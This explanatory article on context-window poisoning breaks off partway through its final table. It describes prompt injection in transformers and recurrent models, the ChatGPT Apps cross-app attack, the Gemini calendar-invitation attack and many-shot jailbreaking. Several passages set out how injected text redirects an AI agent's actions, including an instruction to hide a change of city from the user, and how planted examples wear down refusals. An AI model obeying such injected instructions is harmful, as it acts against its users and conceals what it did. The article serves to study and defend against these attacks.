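# Context-window poisoning: how injected content persists in transformer contexts and recurrent state

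## What a language model keeps from what it has read

Context-window poisoning is an attack on a language model through the input it receives during use. An attacker puts text or an image where the model will process it, such as a web page, an email or a file, and that content keeps affecting the model's outputs, sometimes many turns later. The attack does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

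How long injected content affects a model depends on what the model and the software around it keep. Chat software keeps the text of the conversation. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, also keeps a numerical record of every token it has processed. A recurrent model keeps a single memory of fixed size and rewrites it as it processes more text. Injected content can last in any of these, and each requires a different method to remove it.

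### Tokens, turns and resent history

Language models process text and images as tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and they write by predicting one token after another. The context window is the set of tokens a model can draw on when it produces the next one. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, compares it to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the large body of text used in training. Most current Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens, and the others have 200,000. The window includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, documents, images, the results of tools such as web search, and the model's own replies. In a long session, much of this material comes from people neither the developer nor the user has met.

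The programming interfaces developers use to reach these models are stateless by default. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the client sends the full history of the conversation with every new message. If the model fetched a web page in the second turn, the client sends the text of that page again with every later turn. A developer can also make up earlier replies and attribute them to the model, which has no separate record to check them against.

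Anthropic and OpenAI now offer to store the conversation on their servers, so that the client sends only what is new. This saves the developer some work but doesn't shorten the model's input. When a developer chains responses this way, OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input tokens at each turn.

An injected span, the stretch of tokens or the image that the attacker supplied, appears in full in the context on every turn until something shortens the history. A chat interface may drop the oldest turns first, and developers can clear old tool results. Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter one, usually a summary that the model writes.

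### Instructions and data in one sequence

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is the best-known way of exploiting this arrangement. In direct injection, the person typing to the model writes text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation and hides instructions in material the model will read on a user's behalf. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) pointed this out, introduced the indirect form, and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on code-completion tools.

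In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV against a job description. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes the same situation more generally, treating the prompt as trusted because the system's designers wrote it and the data as untrusted because it comes from retrieved documents, tool results or web pages.

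In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can close that hole with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. The software joins the system prompt, the user's question and the fetched page into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. The markers between the parts are also tokens. Training can teach a model to favour whatever follows the developer's marker, but this is a learned tendency and it can fail.

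David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. This is a cautious forecast about current designs, but it rests on a much more certain observation, that the model receives its input as one undivided sequence.

Prompt injection and context-window poisoning overlap but are not the same. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions against the wishes of the developer or user, and the harm may end within one reply. Context-window poisoning covers any attacker-supplied content that changes later outputs, even content with no instructions, such as a false statement or a slightly altered photograph.

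### How attention divides its weight

Inside a transformer, tokens influence one another through attention. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current internal representation by learned matrices. The query describes what the token is looking for, the key describes what it offers to other tokens, and the value holds the information it passes on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HijackKV*, give the standard formula for the output at the newest token:

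$$\text{Attention}(q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $q$ is the newest token's query, the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of all tokens up to and including that one, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The head first takes the product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which gives every token $i$ a score $s_i$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

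$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Two properties of this formula matter for injected content. A token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it, and the exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight.

Suppose an injected span is 50 tokens long, each of its tokens scores 2, and every other token in a 10,000-token context scores 0. The span contributes $50 \times e^2$, or about 369, to the softmax denominator, and the other 9,950 tokens contribute 1 each. The span's share of the attention is therefore 369 out of 10,319, or 3.6%. In a 100,000-token context, its share falls to 0.4%. If its tokens score 6 instead, the span contributes about 20,171, which gives it 67% of the attention in the shorter context and 17% in the longer one.

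| Score of the span above other tokens | Share of attention, 10,000 tokens | Share of attention, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 67% | 17% |

Padding a context weakens a span, but a high enough score can offset this. To receive half of the attention, the span needs a score lead of about 5.3 in the shorter context and 7.6 in the longer one. An attacker would therefore need to raise the score by only 2.3 points to offset ten times as much surrounding text.

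In real contexts, the other tokens do not all score 0. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a relevant item can lose its share of attention. The first, which the paper calls softmax dilution, is the growth of the denominator. The second is that, among many competing tokens, at least one is likely to score high by chance. If the competing scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $N$ grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, so a fixed lead becomes less safe as $N$ increases. Both effects work against an attacker's span as well as honest content, but the attacker can choose wording to raise the span's score.

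The attention score also depends on the query, which changes with each token. A span may score low while the conversation is about travel plans and high once the user asks about investments. This is one way an attack can stay inactive until a trigger question, an ordinary later question from the user, activates it. But a high attention weight doesn't always mean a large influence on the answer, because a model has many heads and layers, and a span that dominates one head may contribute little to the final prediction.

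Attention scores also depend on position. Transformers use position encodings to include each token's place in the calculation, so identical passages can receive different scores in different places. In an extreme case, a head may ignore content altogether. *InfoFlow* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to add the first three numbers in a sequence. It gave a third of the attention to each of the first three positions and none to the others, regardless of what the numbers were.

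General-purpose models show a milder version of this. Ghaffari and colleagues measured the average attention that Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, gave to sentences at each position in a prompt, regardless of content. With 20 or 50 filler sentences, the curve was U-shaped, with more attention on the beginning and end of the passage than on the middle. With 100, the curve had a sharp step. They link the step to Gemma's design, in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens. Llama-3-8B, which has no such layers, gave a smooth curve, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the cause. The results imply that injected text can gain or lose influence as the conversation around it grows, even if the text itself stays the same.

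### The KV cache and the two routes of influence

When a transformer writes a reply, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change from one step to the next, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. For each new token, the model computes one query, one key and one value per head, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with every stored key. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) points out that a stored pair may contribute to the output at any later step. The cache's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the context, so some systems limit its size and discard the entries they rate as least important.

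The cache can also remain after a request ends. Many serving systems compare a new request with earlier ones and reuse the stored keys and values for the opening text that matches. When a client resends the history, the server can then skip the part it has already processed.

From the second layer up, each cached key and value depends on what its token attended to in lower layers, as well as on the token itself. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Attention then mixes in values from earlier tokens, and the next layer computes its keys and values from the result.

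*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, illustrates the effect with a photograph of a sleeping cat and a television showing football. The researchers asked one question about the television and another about the cat. When the photograph came before the question, the model represented it identically in both cases, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. When the question came first, the two representations of the photograph diverged from layer to layer, and their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) fell to 0.825 at the last layer.

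In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) compare the cache of a passage processed after another passage with the cache of the same passage processed alone. The stored keys and values differ even though the passage's tokens are the same.

Injected text can influence a later answer by two routes. On the direct route, the token being written attends to the injected text itself. On the relayed route, it attends to tokens between the injected text and the answer, whose keys and values contain information from the injected text because those tokens attended to it earlier.

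A harmless experiment in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* separates the direct route from the relayed one. On 250 yes/no items, the researchers blocked only the position where the answer appears from attending to the words of the question. Accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532, but the model would have been left guessing if the direct route were the only one. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy to the punctuation and closing words between the question and the answer, which had already picked up the question's content. Because accuracy was close to chance even without the block, the experiment is better evidence that the relayed route exists than of how much information it can carry.

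The relayed route does not work for every attack. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) hid attack images from the model just before the trigger question. An existing type of attack image never succeeded under this condition, but images they optimised for it still worked.

Deleting the span's own entries from the cache closes the direct route but not the relayed one, because the entries of later tokens don't change. Recomputation, or rebuilding the internal state from text without the span, also removes the influence stored in those later entries. A system that reuses its cache only for matching beginnings does this automatically. If a developer deletes a web page from the history, the text after it no longer matches the stored sequence, so the server has to process that text again.

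Even then, a claim from the page may survive if the model repeated it in a reply, because that reply is still part of the history and recomputation processes it like any other text.

### Recurrent state

Recurrent models, including the Mamba family of state space models, avoid the growing cache. They keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers, and update it at every token. Learned factors called gates set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to write. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers.

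A purely recurrent model has no separate entry for each token, so it cannot go back to an injected span after processing it. Any influence that remains is mixed into the state with everything else. An operator therefore cannot delete the span and can only restore an earlier copy of the state or recompute it from clean text. Because the state has limited space, later input may displace traces of the span. It may also displace legitimate content, which an attacker may try to bring about.

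Earlier tokens can still have a strong effect on later output. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) tested two generations of Mamba on factual questions. When the researchers blocked information in the later-middle layers from flowing from a sentence's subject to its last token, the probability of the correct answer dropped markedly, as it did in GPT-2, an early transformer. The test involved ordinary facts and no attack, but it shows that a fixed-size state can carry specific content forward to the point where the model uses it.

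### Other meanings of "context poisoning"

Security researchers use "context poisoning" and similar phrases for adversarial injection, in which someone deliberately supplies harmful content. "Context-window poisoning" has only this meaning, but outside security research "context poisoning" refers to two kinds of accident. Figures from one setting do not transfer easily to another.

Ghaffari and colleagues use "context poisoning" to mean the effect of accumulating irrelevant material. They start from a short prompt, add tokens that leave the correct answer unchanged, and measure how far accuracy falls. If $A(N)$ is accuracy at length $N$ and $N_0$ is the short length, the amount of poisoning is $P(N) = A(N_0) - A(N)$. This definition doesn't involve an attacker. Anthropic calls a similar decline "context rot". The mathematics of competing scores is the same for irrelevant material as for an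 injected span, but the effect of accidental clutter is a poor guide to the effect of text that someone has optimized to score well.

Developers of AI agents also call a context poisoned when the model builds on its own earlier error. An agent might invent a file name in one step and then spend the next ten looking for the file. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn, so the error returns just as an injected span would. Deleting the passage helps in both cases, but a filter that checks material from outside would miss the agent's own error.

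Poisoning a model's training data is a different attack from poisoning its context window. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM poisoning" only for attacks on training or fine-tuning. It distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training examples and the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and supplies the finished model. Both attacks change the model's weights, so everyone who uses the model gets the altered weights.

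Research on poisoned weights and research on context-window poisoning both use the terms "trigger" and "persistence", but with different meanings. In the review by Fendley and colleagues, a trigger is usually an attacker's modification to an input, such as an inserted string of letters, whereas the trigger question in a context attack can come from an unsuspecting user. Persistence in the review includes surviving further fine-tuning on clean data. In context-window poisoning, it means surviving further turns of conversation or the removal of the source. Starting a new session ends a context attack if no saved text, cached entry or recurrent state carries over, but a model with poisoned weights is compromised in every session.

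## Injected text that stays in the conversation: the ChatGPT apps case

In ChatGPT, outside developers can add text to the conversation history, which the model receives again on every turn. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps in October 2025 to let these developers run their software inside a conversation, and by May 2026 its directory listed 888 apps. Wang, Jha and Lin showed in *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) that one app can leave text in the conversation that later changes how the model uses another developer's app.

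### How apps share a conversation

A user connects an app once and can then use it in any chat. The app runs on its developer's server and offers tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a hotel search. The model chooses the tool and its arguments, and it may call an app the user hasn't named. The results go into the same context as the user's messages, the model's replies and the results from every other app. A user can therefore find a flight with one app and ask ChatGPT to add the departure to a calendar app from another company.

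ChatGPT apps can't call one another's tools. When Wang and colleagues tried to make one app do this, ChatGPT returned an error every time. The model can call both apps' tools, so an attacker who controls one app has to get the model to call the other's. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker tricks it into using permissions that the attacker lacks.

An app can add text to the context by returning a tool result. OpenAI also gives every app a documented function, sendFollowUpMessage, which posts a message into the conversation and prompts the model to respond. A recipe app might use it to ask the model for substitutions after listing the ingredients. Wang and colleagues found the function in 75 of the 888 apps. Some apps compose the message at runtime from text on their own servers, so a reviewer who inspects the code before publication can't know what the app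 will send.

OpenAI trains its models to rank messages by role, with system instructions first, the user's messages second and tool output last. A follow-up message normally has the lowest rank, but the function accepts two undocumented settings, one that raises the message to system rank and one that hides it from the user's screen. Wang and colleagues found no third-party app using either setting in the code they could analyse.

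### The hotel search

The researchers built a malicious attractions finder and a harmless hotel-booking app with a single search tool. In the main test, the user asks the attractions finder for viewpoints near Tokyo and receives a genuine list. The app also posts a follow-up message claiming that the user is really going to Osaka and that hotel searches should use that city. The message tells the model to answer with a short pleasantry so that its reply doesn't reveal the change.

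Nothing more happens until the user asks for hotels, which is the trigger question. The model then calls the hotel app with Osaka as the location, and the app returns accurate results for the wrong city. A user who notices will probably blame the hotel app or the model, because the attractions finder plays no visible part in that turn.

In a second version, the injected message told the model to call the hotel app immediately, although the user hadn't asked for a hotel. A user is more likely to notice this. The model also acts in its next response, so only the Osaka version tests whether the injected text still works on a later turn.

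Both versions succeeded on all six models tested in May 2026: o3, two GPT-5.2 models, and one each of GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. One of the GPT-5.2 models treated the app's message as if the user had written it. For that model, the researchers reworded the message to read like a user correcting an earlier mistake.

These results show that the attack is possible, but not which model is more resistant or how long the injected text remains effective. Wang and colleagues ran several fresh conversations for each model and version, but they report only a tick for each combination, without the number of conversations, the success rate or the number of turns between the injected message and the hotel request. They also wrote both apps themselves and never submitted the malicious one to OpenAI, so they did not test whether it would pass review.

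They made two further comparisons as controls. In one, they sent messages at normal and at system rank and observed a clear difference in the direction that OpenAI's ranking predicts, though they give no figures. In the other, they tried ten ways of getting text from an app into the context of GPT-5.5 Thinking. Four changed the model's later behaviour:

- a follow-up message at normal rank
- a follow-up message at system rank
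- a function that places a quotation above the user's input box, which takes effect if the user presses send
- the description an app supplies for its own tool

Most of the other attempts failed before the model could read the text, because ChatGPT stored it elsewhere, removed it or didn't support the function. Structured data in a tool result did reach GPT-5.5, but none of the variants the researchers tried worked.

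Tool results are a standard route for indirect prompt injection. Wang and colleagues argue that tool results would remain an equivalent route if OpenAI removed the follow-up function. Their test doesn't support this for GPT-5.5, which followed instructions in follow-up messages but resisted those in tool results. They attribute the resistance to safety training, though they couldn't observe the cause. Different wording might overcome it.

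### OpenAI's response

The researchers reported the function and its undocumented settings to OpenAI on March 9, 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report but ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. In May 2026, every connected app could still use the function and the settings.

Wang and colleagues recommend removing the undocumented settings, showing every follow-up message with the name of the app that sent it, and asking the user before the model moves from one app to another. They oppose removing the function because this would break what they call a substantial fraction of existing apps, about 8% by their count. Their stronger argument is that apps would still have other ways to write into the context. They regard giving each app its own context as the lasting fix, although some text would still have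 to pass between contexts.

### The Gemini calendar invitation

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants without the victim having to install anything. The attacker needs only the victim's email address to send a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. If the victim's settings allow the invitation into the calendar, the title stays there. When the victim later asks Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini retrieves them and the title enters its context.

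The researchers call this short-term context poisoning because it affects a single session. In one demonstration, Google Assistant read abusive text aloud when the user asked about meetings. In another, Gemini recommended a Kickstarter project, with a link, after the user thanked it for the list of events. The injected title contained an instruction to include the recommendation in every later reply, though the researchers describe only one such reply. They argue that an attacker could use the same method to deliver a phishing link, but did not demonstrate this separately.

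They also used the invitation to reach other parts of the system. Gemini's central model, the orchestrator, assigns work to specialised agents for services such as Calendar and Google Home. Each agent has a private context, and one agent can't start another. These restrictions should stop text in the calendar from being used to control the user's home, but the Calendar agent returns its output, including the meeting title, to the orchestrator.

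The injected instructions told the orchestrator to wait until the user said something like "thanks" before acting. By the time the user replied, the title was already in the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator is allowed to start other agents. With this delay, Nassi and colleagues opened windows, turned on a boiler, streamed the user's video through Zoom and sent meeting titles to an outside server. Short-term poisoning can also change Gemini's long-term memory, and those changes last beyond the session.

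As with the ChatGPT attacks, these are demonstrations without success rates. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk to users. They scored risk by combining estimated harm with estimated ease of attack, so the figure doesn't measure how often the attacks work.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025, and Google introduced several defences before the researchers published. Gemini now asks for confirmation before sensitive operations, including controlling devices and acting across applications. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google says the defences worked when it reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests, but its statement includes no figures.

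Confirmation helps when the attack needs Gemini to open a window or start a video call. It doesn't help when the harm is in the reply itself, as with the abusive message, so the user depends on the classifiers in that case. It would also do little for the ChatGPT hotel search, because the user has asked for a search and would probably approve it unless the confirmation clearly displayed the city.

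### Which of the three properties is new

Wang and colleagues call their attack cross-app context poisoning and classify it as a variant of indirect prompt injection. They argue that three properties set it apart: the text persists across turns, takes effect through a different app, and arrives through an official interface. They don't cite the Gemini attacks, which had already demonstrated the first property and part of the second.

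Persistence is not new. The meeting titles stayed in Gemini's session and took effect on a later turn, and any injected text will persist in a chat that resends its history. Attackers can choose instructions that exploit this persistence, but such instructions are also already familiar. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection attacks, includes instructions that depend on a condition and instructions that request a lasting change to the agent.

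Injected text had reached across apps before, when text from Google Calendar led Gemini to operate Google Home, a browser and Zoom. But the attacker in those attacks was an outsider, and most of the components belonged to Google. In ChatGPT, the attacker and the victim can be two independent developers on the same platform. This creates a different motive, since a developer could make a competitor's app appear unreliable without touching its servers.

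The official channel, which OpenAI built so that apps could ask the model for something, is the part of this case most likely to be new. An attack through a meeting title works because the model treats data as an instruction, whereas a follow-up message is supposed to be an instruction. A filter that searches for instructions in data can't separate malicious follow-up messages from legitimate ones, because both have the same form. It would have to judge whether the request serves the user. The GPT-5.5 test also suggests that the channel can affect whether an attack succeeds.

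### Repeated exposure in agents

In a chat, each new message from the user gives the injected text another opportunity to affect the model. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in steps, provides such opportunities without waiting for the user. It calls a tool, the software adds the result to the context, and the model processes the whole context again before choosing its next action. *ARGUS* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, expresses this as

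$$a_t = \pi(q, C_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $q$ is the user's request, $C_t$ is everything the agent has taken in while working, and $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing an action. A span that enters at step 3 is still in $C_t$ at step 20, unless the software has shortened the context. In *Zombie Agents* (2026), ordinary injected text disappeared once it fell outside a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent part of the history.

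Suppose an agent has the same chance $p$ of obeying the span at every step, and that the steps are independent. The chance that it obeys at least once in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, the chance that the agent follows the injected text at least once is 33% over 20 steps and 64% over 50. An agent that resists in 98% of decisions would therefore be unsafe on a long task, since the attacker may need only one bank transfer.

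In practice, the steps are unlikely to be independent, because the model processes the same span each time and the context also includes its earlier decision to ignore that span. Measurements of how an injection's success rate changes with the number of steps since it appeared are hard to find. The closest are in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injections in the tool results of simulated tasks.

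The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with extended reasoning turned off. In the banking tasks, it obeyed the injection in 48% of runs, and 71% of those successful attacks came after the step where it first read the injection. In tasks set in a Slack workspace, it obeyed in 68% of runs, and 34% of the successes came later. A test that checked only the agent's first decision would have missed these delayed actions.

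A delayed action doesn't prove that rereading the span caused it. The agent may have accepted the instruction at once and completed some of the user's task first. To find out how much was already settled, Jia and colleagues replayed each run up to the point where the agent first read the injection. They then let it continue from that point several times and recorded whether it obeyed at any later step. Their measure is the read-time share:

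$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that the agent obeys when it continues from starting point $s$, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall rate at which it obeys. $V$ is 1 if each starting point determines whether the agent obeys, and 0 if the probability of obeying is the same from every starting point.

For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, $V$ was 0.91 across four groups of tasks. Repeated runs from the same point disagreed in only 7% of cases. They would disagree much more often if the agent had an independent chance of acting at each step. Many of the delayed actions therefore probably resulted from something already settled when the agent read the injection.

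Extended reasoning left more of the outcome open, but its effect on safety depended on the model:

| Model and tasks | Read-time share, reasoning off → on | Runs that obeyed, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four groups | 0.91 → 0.62 | 42% → 32% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.53 → 0.30 | 6% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 0.52 → 0.39 | 62% → 80% |

The fall in Gemini's read-time share is small enough that chance could explain it. Even so, its outcomes were much less settled than Qwen's with reasoning off, so a single test run is a weaker guide to what Gemini will do next time. A low read-time share doesn't show that rereading is responsible, because some of the variation arises while the agent reasons in the same step where it first reads the injection.

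In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) found that allowing an agent more turns had little effect on how often it followed injected instructions. When the injection was in the first tool result, GPT-4o-mini followed it in 60% of runs with a limit of three or five turns and in 65% with a limit of seven. Each condition had 20 runs, so the difference is a single run. Most tasks ended within three steps, so the higher limits rarely gave the agent more decisions to make.

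Rashidi also found that success fell from 60% to 10% when the injection moved from the first tool result to the third. In 13 of the 20 runs with the injection in the third result, the agent finished before reaching it. The drop isn't evidence that injected text loses its influence over time, because the experiment didn't vary how long ago the agent had read the injection.

Other work covers delayed effects but doesn't measure them in a conversation. *AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of hijacked agent runs, includes 900 in which the agent reads an injection, continues with its task and obeys later. Because that number depends on how its creators assembled the dataset, it doesn't measure how often agents behave this way. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found no consistent decline in attack success after up to five harmless interactions, but the instruction was in the agent's saved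 memory.

None of these studies compared runs that kept the injected span with runs that deleted it and recomputed the context after the agent's first decision. If the agent then obeyed the injection more often in the runs that kept the span, the difference would show how much rereading it adds.

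## What a longer context adds: planted examples and competing text

A longer context window lets an attacker inject more text, but each injected span also competes with more surrounding text for the model's attention. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately. Some fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour and measure how the model's answers change as they add more. Others hide one useful fact among irrelevant text and measure how often the model finds it. A few studies from 2026 test indirect prompt injection itself in short and long contexts.

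### Many-shot jailbreaking

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could process several novels at once. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic researchers, showed that an attacker could use the extra room for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse.

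They filled a prompt with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then added the request they wanted the target model to answer. They generated the exchanges with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a few English words paired with their French translations will translate the next English word. Similarly, a model given enough exchanges in which the assistant complies tends to comply too.

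As in direct prompt injection, the attacker is usually the person sending the prompt. The basic version also needs an API that accepts made-up earlier replies, and the ChatGPT and Claude chat apps did not accept them. The attack still counts as context-window poisoning because the planted examples change the model's later answers.

On questions about malicious uses, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. In a separate test of yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) adopt the harmful behaviour.

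The examples did not have to cover the topic of the final request, as long as they were varied. When the final request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. An attacker could therefore use the method to request something they could not write an example of themselves.

### The power law

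Counting harmful answers gives little information while they are rare. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer, even when it would almost never have written one. They found that it followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = Cn^{-\alpha} + K$$

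The left side is the average negative log-likelihood, which falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the examples take effect, and $K$ is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows.

Suppose $C$ is 8, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 0. These values are only illustrative, and the last column treats the average as if it came from a single answer.

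| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Each fourfold increase in examples halves the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer. A developer who tested this model with one example would see almost no harmful answers, but on the same curve, most answers would be harmful with 256 examples.

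The researchers found power laws in harmless tasks too, including trivia and logic questions. They take this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without also making models worse at learning from useful examples. Larger Claude 2.0 models tended to learn faster from the examples and so needed fewer. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer open model.

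### What the mitigations changed

A defence can raise $C$, which makes the harmful answer less likely at the start, or lower $\alpha$, which makes each further example less useful to the attacker. In the illustration, if $C$ doubled to 16, the attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 61%. If $\alpha$ were close to zero, adding examples would barely help.

Every training method that Anil and colleagues tried mainly raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. They tested supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers. They then repeated both with many-shot attacks in the training data. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples, but it still learned from examples in the prompt about as quickly as before.

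They conclude from this that such training can't protect a model against arbitrarily long prompts. This is an extrapolation, since the targeted training used attacks with at most ten examples, and the tests of the fine-tuned models used at most 30. They also accept that raising $C$ might be enough for a product with a limited context window. But an attacker could undo some of that protection by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

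When the attack used 205 examples, adding demonstrations of refusals to the prompt before the user's input reduced success on deception requests only from 61% to 54%. Warnings placed before and after the input reduced it to 2%, though the researchers did not measure whether the warnings also made the model refuse harmless requests. In its post announcing the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic reported that it had briefed other developers in advance and added mitigations to its own systems.

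### Newer models, and fewer examples

Newer models still learn harmful patterns from their input, and a long prompt is not always necessary. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a newer attack on GPT-5.4 that uses at most eight examples. The number of harmless examples stayed at three while the number of harmful ones varied:

| Harmful examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
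| Attack success | 0% | 28% | 56% | 54% | 70% | 94% |

The number of examples needed depended on the request. One was enough for lock-picking, while requests about stealing passwords needed all five.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found a similar increase in seven models that process images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. Success rose with both the number of harmful examples and their share of all examples. The paper explains this by treating each example as evidence about which kind of answer the context calls for, so harmful examples make a harmful answer more likely and harmless ones make it less likely.

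Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, report results that are hard to reconcile with this explanation. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Attack success depended mainly on context length rather than on whether they filled that length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Meaningless filler text also worked, and on the Llama models harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones, and often better.

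Success peaked at prompt lengths of 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell for longer prompts, and rose again near the maximum length.

But the prompts in these experiments also opened with an instruction intended to jailbreak the model. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context approached its maximum length. The results suggest that a long input makes a model worse at refusing, especially when another part of the prompt already encourages it to comply. A long prompt full of harmful examples could both teach the model the pattern and weaken its refusals, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Anil and colleagues measured how much each effect contributes.

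### A limit on finding the right passage

An attacker may also want the model to miss something true. Ghaffari and colleagues prove a theorem about how often a model can find the one passage it needs among irrelevant text.

The theorem describes a single attention calculation. The context contains one decisive piece of evidence, whose score is at most $\gamma$, and $N$ distractors, which are items that compete with it. The distractors' scores are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. A temperature $\tau$ divides every score before the softmax, so a lower temperature concentrates attention on the highest scores. If the evidence's attention weight falls below a threshold $\rho$, the model answers correctly with probability at most $a_0$, the base accuracy. Let $b$ be the score at which a single distractor can push evidence scoring $\gamma$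 down to the threshold:

$$b = \gamma + \tau\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

If $p$ is the chance that one distractor scores below $b$, the theorem caps the model's expected accuracy at

$$a_0 + (1-a_0)\,p^N$$

Because the scores follow a normal distribution, $p$ equals $\Phi(b/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

The proof uses only the highest-scoring distractor. With a threshold of 0.5, the logarithm is zero and $b$ equals $\gamma$. If any distractor scores as high as the evidence, the two would split the attention equally if they were alone in the context. The other distractors also take a share, so the evidence gets less than half. To keep half of the attention, the evidence must outscore every distractor. Each distractor scores below $\gamma$ with probability $\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)$, and all $N$ do so with probability $\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$.

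The average distractor's score stays near zero, but the highest score rises with the number of distractors. With an evidence margin of 3 standard deviations, a single distractor has a 0.135% chance of reaching the evidence's score. The table shows what happens with many distractors, assuming a base accuracy of 0.

| Distractors | Highest accuracy the bound permits, margin of 3 | Margin needed for the bound to permit 90% |
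|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | about 0.0001% | 4.3 |

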